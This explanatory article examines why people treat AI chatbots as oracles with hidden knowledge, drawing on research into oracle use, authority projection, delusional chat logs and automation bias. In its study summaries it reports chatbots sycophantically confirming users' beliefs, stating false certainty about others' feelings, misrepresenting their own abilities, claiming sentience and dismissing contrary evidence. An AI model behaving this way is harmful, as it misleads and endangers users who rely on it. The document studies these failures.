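# Correcting users who treat an AI as an oracle with hidden knowledge

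## What does it mean to treat an AI as an oracle?

Some people believe that AI chatbots have *hidden knowledge*, meaning knowledge that no ordinary source could give them, such as what another person privately thinks, what will happen next month or what the authorities are hiding. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her former partner looks at everything she posts but never writes to her, and she asks what he secretly thinks. The chatbot replies that he still loves her and stays away because he fears she will reject him. She tells a friend that her former partner still loves her, and she decides to wait. The chatbot's only evidence was her message, so its reply was a guess, but she treated it as fact.

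This is called treating the AI as an oracle, after the priestesses and fortune-telling methods that older societies consulted. The word also has two technical meanings. *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing introduced "oracle machines" in 1939. These are theoretical computers with an extra component that answers, in one step, questions no ordinary computer could work out. In AI safety research, an "oracle" is a proposed design for a very advanced system that would only answer questions and take no other action. Neither technical meaning applies to the example of the woman and her former partner.

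### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text the model trained on, later training with human feedback, the company's instructions, the conversation so far and, in many products, a live web search.

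A model's answer comes mostly from its training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers show the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. The training text includes a great many breakup stories, advice columns and novels, so the model can produce a very plausible account of why a man might watch and stay silent. But the text probably includes nothing about the former partner himself, unless he is famous.

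Developers then train the model on people's reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and computer code, developers can instead reward answers that are verifiably correct. Nobody can check a statement about what a particular man feels in this way, so the training has to rely on a person's or another model's opinion of what a good answer looks like. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this stage can encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

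The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a company gives the model before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A company that sells a tarot app can use it to make a general-purpose model write like a fortune-teller. Users can do much the same by first telling the model to act as a great astrologer. The likely next words are then the ones a great astrologer would use.

Whatever the user has typed or uploaded comes next, along with notes from earlier chats in some products. If the chatbot can search the web, the software adds the pages it finds to the model's input. A search might find the former partner's public posts, but it won't find a thought he has told nobody. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps a great deal with mathematics and code, but here those steps would use only the same material.

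A reader cannot tell from the wording of an answer which of these sources it drew on. The sentence about the former partner has the same even tone as one about the boiling point of water. How much trust that tone deserves depends on the chatbot's *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them should happen. Poor calibration is a separate fault from sycophancy, since a chatbot that contradicted every user with total certainty would be badly calibrated without flattering anyone.

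Both faults appear in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used language models to screen and label 1.5 million Claude conversations. In those that risked distorting the user's picture of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed. The second most common was *false precision*, meaning specific, confident detail about something the speaker cannot know. Outright invention was rare. The ranking is rough because a language model produced it by categorizing 132 summaries of grouped conversations.

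### What users credit the model with

Some users who believe a model has hidden knowledge think it can see records that are closed to them. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied fortune-telling with chatbots, mainly the Chinese model DeepSeek, using more than 23,000 posts and comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu and interviews with 26 users and six professional diviners. One woman said her boyfriend drives a lot in a foreign country and doesn't know the traffic rules well. He draws tarot cards, types them into DeepSeek and asks whether he got any traffic violations that day. DeepSeek once replied that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write the ticket. She said the answers almost always matched what happened. The couple relied on the chatbot as if it had access to traffic records.

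Others think the model knows what another person is thinking, as the woman in the opening exchange did. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, distortions most often concerned other people's mental states, and "does he love me" is among the typical questions in their summaries.

People also ask chatbots about their future. One commenter on Xiaohongshu complained that it was already 8 April and DeepSeek had promised a job offer by 7 April. The complaint makes sense only if the commenter had believed, at least half seriously, that the chatbot could know when an offer would come.

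A rarer belief is that the model is in touch with a spirit or a god. *Machine Certainty*, an essay from the ELCA, a Lutheran church body, retells a case from *Rolling Stone* in which a wife said her husband had told her that a chatbot "was teaching him how to talk to God", and sometimes that it was God. People can use a chatbot for religious purposes without believing this. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* covers QuranGPT, which the student Raihan Khan built to answer questions from Islam's holiest text. A person can use it roughly as they would use an index. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld warns of a different risk in the same article, which is that such bots make things up and a user may believe an invented passage is really in the scripture.

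Finally, a user may believe the model has better judgment than they do, without thinking it knows any particular secret. Sharma and colleagues call this *authority projection*. Telling the chatbot "you're the expert on this" is mild, and regularly telling it "you know better than me" is moderate. In severe cases, the user treats the AI as a sovereign or divine authority, saying things such as "I submit to your wisdom completely". Some of the severe conversations were role-play, so such statements are not always sincere.

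A user can shift from one of these beliefs to another. A commenter in the Xiaohongshu data was impressed that a reading had mentioned a change of school in fourth grade, and began to wonder whether the chatbot was still "just" big data.

These differences affect what a correction would have to address. The driver can look up his ticket, and the person waiting for a job offer can check whether it came by 7 April. Only the former partner can say what he thinks, and he may not be honest about it. No test would settle whether a message came from God. "You know better than me" isn't a claim about any single fact, so no single error refutes it. Telling the husband in the *Rolling Stone* story that chatbots have no access to police files would be accurate but wouldn't address what he was claiming.

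### Belief, delegation and deference

It is easy to confuse believing that an AI has hidden knowledge with asking it to decide something, or with sensibly trusting a good source. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies requests for decisions, and uses the term *oracle use* for any request that an AI supply a judgment or decision on a subjective personal question. The paper sorts these requests by the user's goal and, for each type, describes an alternative request that meets a similar need but leaves the judgment to the user.

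| The user wants to | Oracle use | Without oracle use |
|---|---|---|
| understand someone | asks whether a text message means that she is upset | asks for several ways to read the message |
| judge someone's conduct | asks whether a manager's criticism was unfair | asks what would make such criticism fair or unfair |
| choose what to do | asks for a plan for the evening | asks for some options for the evening |
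| write to someone | asks for a message that cancels a meeting | asks for edits to a draft |

The definition cannot depend on what the user believes, because the researchers classify messages from their text alone. One person may think the chatbot can read her boss's mind, while another only wants a second opinion on her boss's email. If they type the same question, both count as oracle use. Figures for oracle use therefore do not measure belief in hidden knowledge.

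Each of the three can occur by itself. Li and colleagues quote a post in which a user announces that DeepSeek found earphones that had been missing for three days. Someone who thinks a fortune-telling session located the earphones believes in hidden knowledge. This is an example of belief alone, because the question was factual and nobody handed over a personal decision. The trust wasn't justified either, since the chatbot had no means of seeing the room.

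People also delegate decisions to AI without believing it has hidden knowledge. One participant, tired of deciding, told Cheng and colleagues that under stress, or when facing big decisions, they "tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me", and that they go back to working things out for themselves once life calms down. Even people who use AI for what looks like pure divination may not believe in it. A student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam told Li and colleagues that the readings made her less anxious and that she did not think they were real.

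Justified deference also differs from treating an AI as an oracle. A tenant who cannot read German pastes a letter from her landlord into a chatbot and acts on the translation. She relies on the chatbot for something any bilingual neighbour could have told her, and she has not asked it what she ought to want. Her trust is justified to the extent that the chatbot translates reliably and she has some reason to think it does. If she kept trusting the translation after a paragraph came out as nonsense, that would be *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself.

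The line between delegation and justified deference is not sharp, and researchers draw it in different places. Sharma and colleagues judge deference by its results. They regard it as often appropriate (most people treat doctors as authorities) and count it as harmful when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit the person's own values. Cheng and colleagues look at the form of the request, though they concede that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is less clear-cut on subjective questions. They count a request for a plan for the evening as oracle use even if the evening goes well. A researcher can apply their measure to a chat log without knowing how things turned out, but it detects a habit, and the user may not hold any false belief that needs correcting.

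### Older oracles and Ask Delphi

At Delphi in ancient Greece, a priestess went into a trance and gave answers, sometimes enigmatic, that people believed came from the god Apollo. Users of the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, toss coins or divide stalks to select a figure of six lines, then read the text for that figure. Some Christians have opened the Bible at random and taken the passage they found as an answer to their question.

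Chance matters in methods like the last two. Keane and Tewari argue that random outcomes make an answer look disinterested because no person chose it. They also argue that nobody can explain how the chance event connects with the question, which lets people attribute the answer to a source beyond human limits. Li and colleagues use the term "ostensive detachment" for the related idea that an oracle is more persuasive when it appears impartial.

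Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether people consulted oracles for information. Early writers such as James Frazer and Edward Tylor thought they did, and considered divination a sincere but mistaken attempt to learn the facts. Many later scholars held that its real use was to settle disputes, support rulers or calm people down. Li and colleagues reply that divination can do those things only if the participants put at least some faith in the answers. That seems right for disputes, where the losing side has to accept the verdict. The exam student is a harder case for them, since she said she felt calmer without believing.

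Chatbots lack a main feature of older oracles, which didn't tailor a specific answer to the person. A coin toss isn't affected by what the person hopes for, and a vague verse leaves the person to work out what it means. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of older oracles to putting the question into words and then noticing one's own reaction, as when disappointment at a coin toss reveals which side one was hoping for. A chatbot's answer is specific and personal, and sycophancy can bend it towards what the user already wants, though it may still look impartial because it comes from a machine.

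The best-known case of people seeing an AI as a moral oracle came before ChatGPT. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a research demonstration called Ask Delphi on the web. Visitors typed in a situation and got a short moral verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the model had learned from 1.7 million judgments by ordinary people recruited online, and that its task was to predict what such people would say. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its predictions were correct 92.8% of the time on unseen examples from the same collection. Accuracy fell to a little over 80% on the public's questions, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*.

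The system had no hidden knowledge, and its makers had published where its verdicts came from. Many people still seemed to think the institute was building a new ethical authority. Yejin Choi, who led the research, called this "an irrational response". Critics partly blamed the presentation. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* argues that ordinary users were unlikely to find the flaws themselves and would be inclined to grant moral authority to something named after an oracle. The style of the answers probably contributed too. Keane, in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*, recalls them as clear and decisive, with no mention of complications or alternatives.

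The team added filters, instructions and disclaimers. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a disclaimer warning people not to use the site "for advice", and predicts that many visitors would miss the context anyway. The site drew three million queries within a few weeks, but that number is little evidence of how many people believed the verdicts. Some visitors were trying to trip the program up, and found that it would approve of genocide if told that it made everybody happy.

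## How often does it happen, and how far does it go?

Three studies from 2026 examined large numbers of real conversations with chatbots, but none measured what share of users believe the model has hidden knowledge. National surveys of what people use AI for don't measure this either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16 percent of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24 percent reported using chatbots for mental health, but a person can do both without believing the chatbot has hidden knowledge.

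The three studies measured behaviour close to the belief that an AI has hidden knowledge. One counted requests for personal judgments, another looked for users who said the AI knew better than they did, and the third examined the chat logs of people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. Their percentages shouldn't be compared directly, because some are shares of messages and others are shares of conversations.

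### Everyday requests for a judgment

Oracle use is common among the personal questions people ask chatbots. Cheng and colleagues first measured it in two public collections with more than 68,000 prompts in total. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and the researchers kept only English messages that included something personal. ThoughtTrace is smaller and newer, and contains prompts that 1,058 people sent to more than 20 models.

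The researchers sorted the prompts with an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels text according to written instructions and whose labels people check against human ones. It gave each prompt one of eight roles, or none. The roles are the four kinds of oracle use and their four counterparts, which leave the judgment to the user.

| The user wants to | Oracle role | Counterpart | Oracle share, WildChat | Oracle share, ThoughtTrace |
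|---|---|---|---|---|
| understand someone | interpreter | contextualizer | over 90% | over 90% |
| judge someone's conduct | evaluator | deliberator | over 90% | over 90% |
| choose what to do | decision-maker | strategist | 44% | 45% |
| write to someone | ghost-writer | editor | 56% | 52% |

Most prompts didn't fit any role because they were stories, code, factual questions or not questions. The judge assigned a role to 18 percent of the WildChat prompts and 38 percent of the ThoughtTrace prompts, and the table covers only those prompts.

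The figures above 90 percent partly reflect how people phrase questions. A question about a friend's puzzling behaviour counts as oracle use unless it asks for several possible explanations, and few people would phrase it that way even to another person. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" also counts, though the person asking may expect only a decent guess. People naturally ask for options when they face a decision, so the near-even split for decisions is better evidence of how they use the chatbot.

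Users who believe the AI has hidden knowledge would probably appear in the top two rows, along with users who only want a second opinion. Interpreter requests include questions about what someone else thinks or feels, and evaluator requests include predictions, such as whether a relationship will get better. But the judge used the interpreter label too freely, and human annotators agreed with fewer than half of those they checked.

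To follow individuals over time, Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let people upload their ChatGPT or Claude chat history. Of 932 people who began the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. All 52 lived in the United States, regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with one, so the group leans towards heavy users. They donated 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, and the judge assigned a role to 30,645 of these.

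Among those personal messages, the odds of oracle use rose by 40 percent a year within the same person (odds ratio 1.40, 95 percent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). If half of someone's personal questions ask for a verdict, the odds are 1 to 1. A year later they would be 1.4 to 1, or about 58 percent of the questions, and after another year about 66 percent. Requests to interpret people and situations grew fastest. Requests for a decision also grew, while requests for a range of approaches became less common. The researchers compared each person with their own earlier messages, which matters because the earliest three months contain only 82 messages from three donors, while the latest three contain 23,714 from all 52.

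Oracle use stayed roughly flat as a share of the donors' messages (an odds ratio of 1.09, which chance could easily explain). One reason is that donors asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them less often over time. Excluding those requests, oracle use rose as a share of all messages. The donors' total messages to chatbots also doubled every year, and oracle requests per person slightly more than doubled.

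Data from fifty-two volunteers is weak evidence about the public. WildChat, which covers an earlier and shorter period, showed no overall rise, although interpretation requests became more common there too. The models also changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, and a better chatbot may attract more questions of this kind even if people's beliefs about it stay the same.

In ThoughtTrace, men made more oracle requests than women, and people aged 34 and under made more than older people. The 52 donors were too few to confirm the age difference. About 15 percent of the donors' messages about work and learning were oracle use, and the share was the same for messages about relationships and social life.

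Before they saw an analysis of their history, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide what to do third, but it came first in the data. They ranked getting information to make a judgment second, but it came second to last. The wording may explain part of this gap. Someone who looks up average salaries before asking for a raise could fairly say that the AI gave them information for a judgment, but the judge would treat the lookup as a factual question and assign it no role.

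Still, nearly all the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and two thirds of their written comments expressed surprise. One person wrote about asking the AI what to think or do, "I knew I used it a lot, but not ..." About half of the donors thought they used AI the right amount, and almost as many said they used it more than they would like. When the researchers asked donors for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on the AI's judgment, but nobody checked whether they did.

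The donors' reasons for asking an AI bear more directly on what they believe about it. The most common were that AI is available when they need it (81 percent), that it is faster or easier than asking a person (65 percent) and that it feels less judgmental (58 percent). None of these implies a belief that the chatbot has special knowledge. Convenience could account for a lot of everyday oracle use, though perhaps not all of it, since people in a separate experiment sent more oracle requests to a partner labelled as AI than to one labelled as human. A model that answered every such request by explaining what it can't know would often be correcting a belief the user doesn't hold.

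### Deference in conversations with Claude

A question alone shows little about how much authority the user gives the answer, so Sharma and colleagues looked for people who said outright that they saw Claude as an authority. They used 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including authority projection. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

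| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example phrase | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | as a tool or a peer, free to disagree with it | | nearly all |
| Mild | now and then as the authority in some field | "you're the expert on this" | about 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | regularly as a better judge than themselves | "you know better than me" | about 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | as a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | about 1 in 3,900 |

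Severe cases outnumbered moderate ones on this scale, unlike on every other scale in the study. This suggests that the severe category contains something besides extreme belief, and a closer look at the conversations supports this. Sharma and colleagues grouped 539 of the flagged conversations by the role that the user gave the AI. The most common role was an expert or mentor. In the next most common pattern, the user was the master and the AI the servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. In other conversations the user called the AI "Master" as part of role-play, and some matches were only comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the AI's replies.

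A smaller group treated the AI as a spiritual or divine authority. These users addressed it as "goddess", "Lord" or "Archangel Michael", asked for channeled messages and accepted without verification what it told them about their souls and life purposes. Some deferred to it on marriage and career. This is the clearest sign in the Claude data of belief in a supernatural source. The 1 in 3,900 rate amounts to fewer than 400 conversations in the whole sample, and this group accounts for only a fraction of them.

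The rates also miss users who privately regard the chatbot as all-knowing but ask plain questions, since they would count as "none". The mild rate is the least reliable in the table, because the model's ratings were usually within one level of human ratings, and "none" and "mild" are one level apart.

Even a low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 3,900, about 26,000 of those conversations would be severe cases. Claude's rate may not apply to other chatbots, though, since they behave differently and attract different users.

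Authority projection matters mostly because it tends to accompany signs of harm. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values, such as a user reporting that they had sent a message the AI drafted and immediately regretted it. They found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of a misguided action in 0.018 percent (about 1 in 5,600). Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, these signs were more frequent when authority projection was more severe. Only emotional attachment to the AI had a comparably strong association with them.

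This correlation has at least two plausible explanations. People who defer to the AI may act on its answers more often, or they may just report back more often, which would make their actions easier to detect. The figures leave out users who acted on an answer but never mentioned it, so the true rates are probably higher.

What the AI told people is more relevant to the question of hidden knowledge than the titles they gave it. In about 1 in 1,300 conversations, Claude did something the researchers rated as a severe risk to the user's picture of reality, such as confirming a delusion or presenting invented information as fact. A moderate risk, such as endorsing a questionable belief, appeared in about 1 in 245. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software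 development.

One group of conversations shows false precision in practice. Users described glances, emoji and the time between text messages, and the chatbot told them that the other person loved them, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100%". (These phrases are typical rather than verbatim, because the software paraphrases conversations to protect privacy.) The chatbot often put percentages on outcomes nobody could know and wrote detailed inner monologues for people who weren't there. Users generally took these readings as fact. The woman who asked about her silent former partner would fit in this group.

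Other users asked about hidden enemies. They brought up technical glitches, coincidences and social media activity, and the chatbot treated these as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Later events could then count as further evidence. Most conversations that distorted the user's picture of reality escalated in a similar way. The user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Users rarely tested the belief against anything outside the chat.

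Tarot readings formed a separate group. The chatbot turned cards into instructions, such as "don't send" or "call tomorrow", and into forecasts of other people's feelings, with percentages and timelines. Users asked "what does he feel" and "will she come back", and often returned for another reading before their next decision. They didn't question whether cards were a sound basis for deciding. But divination was one of the less common ways that beliefs became distorted.

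Sharma and colleagues found signs that some people had acted on false beliefs, including beliefs about secret surveillance, dead people who were really alive and the hidden feelings of a romantic interest. These users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation. People who sent a message the AI had scripted were much more likely to express regret, perhaps because they quickly saw the other person's reaction, whereas a belief about someone's secret feelings may never be tested that way.

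These patterns may be becoming more common. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed during the year. The researchers could not identify the cause of the increase.

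### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some logs came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

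The study can describe how the chatbots behaved, but the presence of delusions in the logs is not a finding, because the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of them. After reading the logs, the team wrote definitions for 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The rates below are averages across the 19 people, with each person counted equally, because one participant's log makes up almost a third of the messages and would otherwise dominate the results.

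Two of the definitions relate directly to hidden knowledge. The first covers messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its own capabilities, for example by claiming it can see private data or perform physical tasks, or by making promises it can't keep, such as confidentiality. It also covers claiming limits the chatbot doesn't have and overstating certainty about things nobody can verify, which would include much of what a fortune-teller says. The second covers messages that explicitly claim the user or the user's ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, for instance that the user is chosen or destined. Ordinary compliments don't count.

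Chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65 percent of their messages. They ascribed grand significance in 37.5 percent, misrepresented their abilities in 36.7 percent and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent. In 3.6 percent, they told users that other people admired them or would. Moore and colleagues say in one place that more than 70 percent of messages showed some sign of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80 percent did. Both figures include messages that only restate what the user just said, which a good listener might also do.

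Some of these rates are much more reliable than others. When human raters checked a sample, they agreed with 13 of 14 labels for claims of sentience, but with only 5 of 14 for misrepresented abilities and 4 of 13 for grand significance. The rates for abilities and significance are probably far too high. If only about a third of the ability labels are right, the chatbots misrepresented what they could do in roughly one message in eight. That would still be a lot, but the sample was too small to establish the true rate.

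People also found it hard to judge whether a chatbot was misrepresenting its abilities. One chatbot wrote that it could feel the user's feet on the earth. Two of the three raters said this did not misrepresent its abilities, but the researchers later thought it probably did.

The model labelled 15.5 percent of the users' own messages as delusional. This figure doesn't measure belief in hidden knowledge, because the definition of delusional excludes commonly held beliefs, including astrology and common religions. A message from a user convinced that the chatbot had read the future in a birth chart might not count.

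Conversations tended to go on longer after the chatbot had claimed sentience, misrepresented its abilities or ascribed grand significance. Such messages may hold people's attention, but users who were already absorbed may also have written more and prompted more of these messages.

Moore and colleagues also wrote a short account of what happened to each person. Journalists had already investigated some of these cases, and their reporting supported the events in the logs. One participant came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The researchers had no official diagnoses or health outcomes, but according to the model's labels, most participants had told the chatbot that they had, or thought they had, a mental disorder.

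In the case closest to treating a chatbot as an oracle in the usual sense, a person began by discussing mental health and personal problems with it. They came to believe that the chatbot was omniscient, called it "sacred" and "divine", and said it was developing "a unified theory of everything". Another person was discussing physics with a chatbot when it explained something wrongly. From that error, the person concluded that they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it.

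Only one of the 19 accounts includes a belief that the chatbot is omniscient, though the accounts are brief and may leave things out. More often, people came to believe in a discovery or power of their own, and the chatbot acted as the expert who confirmed it. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, and in four, users felt they had supernatural powers. Telling the person with the physics theory that an AI can't see the future would not have helped much, because they thought the ability was theirs. The chatbot would have had to withdraw its explanation and say what was wrong with it.

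One participant did bring outside evidence to a discussion of whether AI was sentient, showing the chatbot contrary articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence, then persuaded the person that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

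## Why do people believe an AI knows hidden things?

Chat logs record what people told a chatbot, but they rarely show why someone believed the reply. Psychologists have several explanations, but have tested most of them on simpler things than belief in hidden knowledge, such as whether a doctor follows wrong advice. More than one can apply to the same person. The woman who asked about her silent former partner may not have thought to question the answer. She may also have assumed that a computer has no reason to flatter her, or taken its confident tone as a sign that it knew something she didn't.

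### Following a machine without checking

Automation bias can lead people into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation even though other available information shows it is wrong.

The distinction comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students flew a simulated plane, some with a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the computer only usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students with the computer noticed it 59 percent of the time, while students with only the gauges noticed it 97 percent of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction,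 students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Mosier and other colleagues ran a similar test with professional pilots, in which the simulator gave a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

Chatbot users can make both errors. The woman makes an error of omission if the chatbot never mentions that her former partner may simply have lost interest and she doesn't think of it herself. An error of commission is harder to identify in her case because there is no direct measure of what he feels. Medicine allows a clearer test because researchers know the correct diagnosis.

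Even physicians who have learned how chatbots fail can follow their wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

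The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, including the three where everyone received sound advice, so the harm in the other three was probably greater. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

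A machine that starts out accurate may be especially persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
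|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The AI was fictional and made more mistakes than a hospital would probably accept, so the figures don't describe ordinary practice.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right, so the percentage understates how often wrong advice changed a correct judgment. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

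People can give the same wrong answer as a machine without copying it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when physicians saw a wrong suggestion on screen, they gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the software's wrong suggestions were hidden, physicians still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40 percent). The difference could be due to chance. A case that misleads the software may also be hard for people. Similarly, someone who believes a chatbot's account of a former partner's feelings may already have had that account in mind.

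Automation bias also doesn't require any belief that the machine has special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says people may follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or because they regard the system as superior to their own judgment. Only the second reason resembles belief in an oracle. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of the problem to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. A tired doctor may accept a suggestion without checking it, even with an accurate idea of what the software can do.

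### Why a machine seems credible

Advice is more persuasive when it comes from a credible source. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article about atomic submarines was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. More students changed their opinion when the source seemed credible, although the difference had disappeared a month later. Hovland and other colleagues later divided *source credibility* into expertise and trustworthiness. A car dealer may know a car well, but buyers may still doubt that he is telling the truth.

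A chatbot can seem expert because it answers questions on almost any subject, and honest because it has no obvious personal interest in the user's life. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the second inference the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. The shortcut works well for a calculator but less well for a chatbot prone to sycophancy.

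Cheng and colleagues cite several studies in which people expected AI to be more objective and more often correct than humans. One of these, from India, is titled "Because AI is 100% right and safe". But this expectation doesn't always make advice from an AI more persuasive than advice from a person. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under both labels. Some apparent deference to AI may therefore be deference to advice in general.

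Cheng and colleagues tested whether labelling a conversation partner as AI changes what people ask for. Each of 520 US adults chose a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to take a job offer or contact someone they had lost touch with. About half discussed it with a partner labelled as AI. The researchers told the rest that they were talking to another participant, but this partner was also a language model, instructed to act human, with delays that made its replies more believable.

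Oracle requests made up 20.0 percent of the messages to the partner labelled as AI and 11.1 percent of the messages to the partner labelled as human. Most of the difference came from people asking their partner to decide what they should do. About 65 percent of people made at least one oracle request to the AI, compared with 51 percent of those who thought they had a human partner.

The label may not have caused the whole difference, because a model that acts human also writes differently from one that acts as an assistant. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at each person's second message, sent after only one reply, and found shares of 16.9 and 7.9 percent. That reply could still have influenced people, so this check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The difference also persisted when the researchers excluded 68 people who had found the human partner unconvincing.

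The choice of human partner also matters. Participants thought they were talking to someone else in a paid online study, and few people would ask a stranger like that to decide whether to quit their job. Participants might have asked a career adviser as often as they asked the AI. They rated the AI and the supposed human about equally trustworthy, contrary to what the machine heuristic would predict. Their decisions also shifted by about the same amount after either conversation.

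Before the conversation, participants with an AI partner had described AI with a metaphor. Those who chose warmer metaphors were more likely to make an oracle request, with 55 percent higher odds for each standard deviation of warmth. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people consult AI like this because it seems both competent and warm. The machine heuristic accounts only for the apparent competence. A user who asks whether her former partner loves her may also want the answer to come from something on her side.

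A chatbot's real abilities may add to its authority. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people find AI good at factual questions and then expect it to be equally good at personal ones, but they did not test this. Research on children gives some reason to doubt it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) cites experiments in which children preferred people who had been right before, but did not expect specialists to know about things outside their specialty. Such limits are harder to see in a chatbot than in a mechanic who gives medical advice, because a chatbot can answer questions about a tax form and then a friend's silence in the same conversation, with nothing to mark where its knowledge ends.

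### Astrology and religion

Some people may be more inclined than others to believe that an AI can see the future. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Eunhae Lee and colleagues showed 238 people made-up predictions about their own behaviour, which supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. People who believed in the paranormal or had a positive attitude to AI tended to rate the AI predictions higher.

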